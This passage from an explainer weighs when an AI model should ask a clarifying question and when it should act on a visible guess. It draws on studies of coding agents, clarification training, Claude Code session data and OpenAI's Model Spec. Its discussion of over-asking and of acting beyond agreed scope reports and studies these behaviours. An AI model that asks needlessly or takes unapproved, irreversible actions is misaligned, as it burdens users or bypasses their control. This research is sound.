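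The rule also assumes that the developer's answer resolves the uncertainty. If answers help only half the time, a question prevents only half the rework, and the threshold falls from 93% to about 87%.

A more general version covers questions whose answers resolve only part of the uncertainty. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. For example, if someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should ask what wood the table is made of, even though what the family is eating might seem more important.

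For the login bug, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer wants the count reset, a 30% chance that she wants a higher limit and a 20% chance that she wants a shorter lockout. Guessing would waste an average of 15 minutes. Asking which of the three she wants would save all 15. Asking only whether she wants a higher limit would save nine minutes, because a "no" still leaves two possibilities. Asking when she first noticed the bug would save no time if her answer wouldn't change the fix.

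### When a mistake can't be undone

An irreversible action makes a wrong guess more harmful. Suppose the assistant wants to delete old records of failed logins, and the company would need 20 hours to reconstruct them. If asking takes two minutes, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.8% confident that deleting them is right. If it first makes a backup that takes four minutes to restore, the threshold drops to 50%, so making an action reversible can remove the need to ask.

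This works only if someone notices the mistake. The developer would need only seconds to change the limit from fifty back to five, but she may not notice the change until an attacker has guessed a customer's password. The assistant should therefore tell her what it assumed, somewhere she is likely to see it.

Minutes are also a poor measure when the harm falls on someone else, such as that customer. Confidence doesn't give the assistant permission, either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an assistant to stay within a scope of action that it and the user both understand, and to ask before going further, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Even if the assistant is sure the developer would let it unlock customers' accounts, it still needs her approval.

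### What asking recovers in programming tasks

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents benefit from asking questions. The study, first released as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, started with 500 real problem reports from Python projects, all of which human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from. GPT-4o then rewrote each report as a short summary, keeping technical terms but removing much of the detail.

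The agents worked under three conditions: with the full report, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus instructions to ask questions. GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full report. When the report didn't contain the answer, GPT-4o replied that it didn't have that information. It could also reveal which files needed changing.

All six models solved more problems when they asked questions than when they had the summary alone, by as much as 74%, but none did as well as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, with 89% of its full-report success rate, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

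Asking more questions didn't guarantee a better result. Llama asked an average of 2.6 questions, often vague ones like "Are there any existing workarounds?" Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and got the most information, but it tended to search again for the files it needed to change even after being told which ones they were. The two Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. DeepSeek-V2 asked about details of the code that a user might not know.

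These results show the benefit of asking when something is missing. In a separate test, the agents received either the full report or the summary and chose whether to ask. The table shows how often they asked under a mild instruction (they could ask if anything was unclear) and a strong one (asking was critical to success).

| Model | Summary, mild | Full report, mild | Summary, strong | Full report, strong |
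|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strong instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 told the two kinds of request apart quite well. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. The instruction had the opposite of its intended effect on DeepSeek.

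The best pattern depends on how many requests are incomplete. Suppose an assistant gets 200 requests, a question takes two minutes, and every incomplete request leads to 30 minutes of rework unless the assistant asks. Using the rates for the strong instruction, the developer would lose this much time:

| Assistant | Half of the requests are incomplete | 5% are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 3,000 minutes | 300 minutes |
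| Always asks | 400 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Asks like Claude Sonnet 4 | 710 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Asks like Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 552 minutes | 185 minutes |

When half the requests are incomplete, always asking works better than either model, because each missed gap wastes as much time as 15 questions. When few requests are incomplete, always asking is worse than never asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 saves the most time because it asks sparingly.

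The summaries may make it easier than in real life to notice that something is missing, because they lack the code and error messages that people often include even in vague reports. The simulated user was also always available and never got tired of answering. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask more selectively.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, makes the gaps harder to spot. Agents discover them only as they work, and the score combines the share of an agent's questions that were useful with the share of gaps it asked about. With five gaps, an agent that asks about all of them but uses ten questions scores 0.67, and one that asks a single useful question scores 0.33. Leading coding agents did well with complete instructions but much worse when they had to decide whether to ask. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version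 of this score improved both its questions and its success rate, including on kinds of task it hadn't trained on.

### Asking before the request is finished

A question may be easier to answer while the person is still thinking about the subject. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to ask questions while a developer is writing a request. For example, after she lists the payment methods for an online checkout, it might ask what should happen when a payment fails. A small model checks the text as she types and calls a larger one only when it detects a possible problem.

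The researchers tested the system on 100 HiL-Bench tasks containing 353 gaps, with language models playing the people writing the requests. Asking questions both while the request was being written and afterwards addressed 4.5 to 13 percentage points more of the gaps than asking only afterwards. The early questions were most useful for reminding writers of what they had left out, and helped less often with ambiguous or contradictory requirements.

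Some of that gain may come from having a second chance to ask. The study also can't show how much the interruptions would annoy a real developer, who might have been about to provide the missing information.

### Training models to ask better questions

Training that rates only a model's next message can discourage questions, because a direct answer looks more useful than a question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes training that also takes the following exchange into account. Simulated users who mean different things by the same request answer the model's question, and the training favours the question that best helps the model give each user the right answer. Models trained this way did better than those trained on single messages and could learn when a question was unnecessary.

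Pranav M R and colleagues used longer simulated conversations to train Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model then wrote its own description and earned a reward for each hidden detail it recovered.

When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 28% to 78%. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

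The researchers then ran a preregistered test, with a plan filed in advance, in which 76 people used both versions of the model. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The model then wrote a final description, and another model generated the image from it.

| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
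| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner with the trained model, but each exchange was longer. The images also came closer to the photographs, although both gains are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The study didn't measure whether people found the longer questions more tiring or liked the images better.

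The test compares good questions with poor ones more than it compares asking with guessing. It also doesn't show whether the model would stop asking at the right time, because the model always had another question ready and the person decided when to finish. In simulations where the model could decide, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details.

Participants also had the photograph in front of them, so every question about it had an answer. But people who use an assistant often haven't decided what they want, and some would rather leave small decisions to it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) at least tries to avoid questions about unimportant details in programming. It measures how much each kind of missing information affects success and uses the results to train the model in what to ask.

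### A question can make people check less

Good questions can have a hidden downside. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as booking a trip or choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it answered. Everyone got one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one.

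In one case, a person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
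| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and asked for fewer changes based on their preferences. Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But they also accepted flawed answers more often, particularly when the flaw concerned something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those answers, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere.

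In grounding terms, the person had evidence that the assistant understood their preference, and seems to have treated it as evidence that the assistant had met the requirement too. But the answers may also have looked more convincing because they followed preferences people had just expressed. Zheng and colleagues didn't separate the two explanations. The decisions were also imaginary, and people might check more carefully if their own money were at stake.

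Whether less checking is a problem depends on how much time a mistake wastes. The people who answered questions spent about 46 seconds less on each answer. If one answer in ten has a flaw that wastes 30 minutes, accepting 13 percentage points more of the flawed ones adds an average of 0.1 × 0.13 × 30 = 0.4 minutes, or 23 seconds, which is less than the time they saved. If the flaw wastes 20 hours, it adds nearly 16 minutes. So after asking about a decision where a mistake could waste many hours, an assistant should check the related requirements itself and show the person which ones it checked.

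### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 sessions of real work with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

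The table shows the most common reasons, as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
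| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, these interruptions occurred in between 1.6% and 2.9% of all turns. Claude Code might have prevented some of them by asking. But the figures don't measure how often it guessed wrong without anyone noticing, or how many of its questions were unnecessary. Anthropic also warns that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it stops.

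As people gained experience with Claude Code, the share of sessions in which they let it act without step-by-step approval rose from about 20% to over 40%. They also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from giving permission in advance to watching the work and stepping in, which is practical when they can see and undo a mistake. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

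### A question or a visible guess?

OpenAI's guidance favours guessing in many ordinary cases. If someone asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and add that the person can say if they meant another Rochester. By the simple rule, a question is never worth asking if answering it takes as long as correcting a wrong guess.

When asked to write a Valentine's card for someone's husband, the assistant should ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card wouldn't be much use. When someone asks for the Giants' roster, it should ask which team they mean, unless it remembers that they support the San Francisco baseball team. The Rochester and Giants requests are ambiguous in much the same way, so the different treatment must come from judgments about how likely each guess is to be right and how annoying a wrong answer would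 be, and careful people could disagree about either.

People who want assistants to ask more can point to Ambig-SWE, where a few questions recovered much of what the summaries had lost. They can also argue that work based on a wrong guess often looks finished, so the person affected may not know there was a choice to object to or correct.

The argument for guessing is that questions give work back to the person who was trying to delegate it. That person may also be away, so a two-minute question could hold up the job for an hour. If there are too many questions, like the repeated confirmations in the basket game, the person may stop reading them carefully. OpenAI warns that constant requests for approval could lead people to approve everything automatically. A draft can also be easier to judge than an abstract question is to answer, much as a director's rough description in the tangram game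 gives the matcher something to improve.

It makes more sense for an assistant to ask when a mistake would be hard to see or undo. If the person can check a guess at a glance, it makes more sense to state one.

An assistant can often ask a question and start preliminary work at the same time, which OpenAI recommends where possible. For the login bug, it could reset the count of failed attempts after each successful login, leave the limit at five, and tell the developer what it changed. If some customers were still locked out, it could ask her whether anything prevents the company from raising the limit. She could answer when she got back from lunch, and in the meantime customers' failed attempts would no longer carry over after a successful login.
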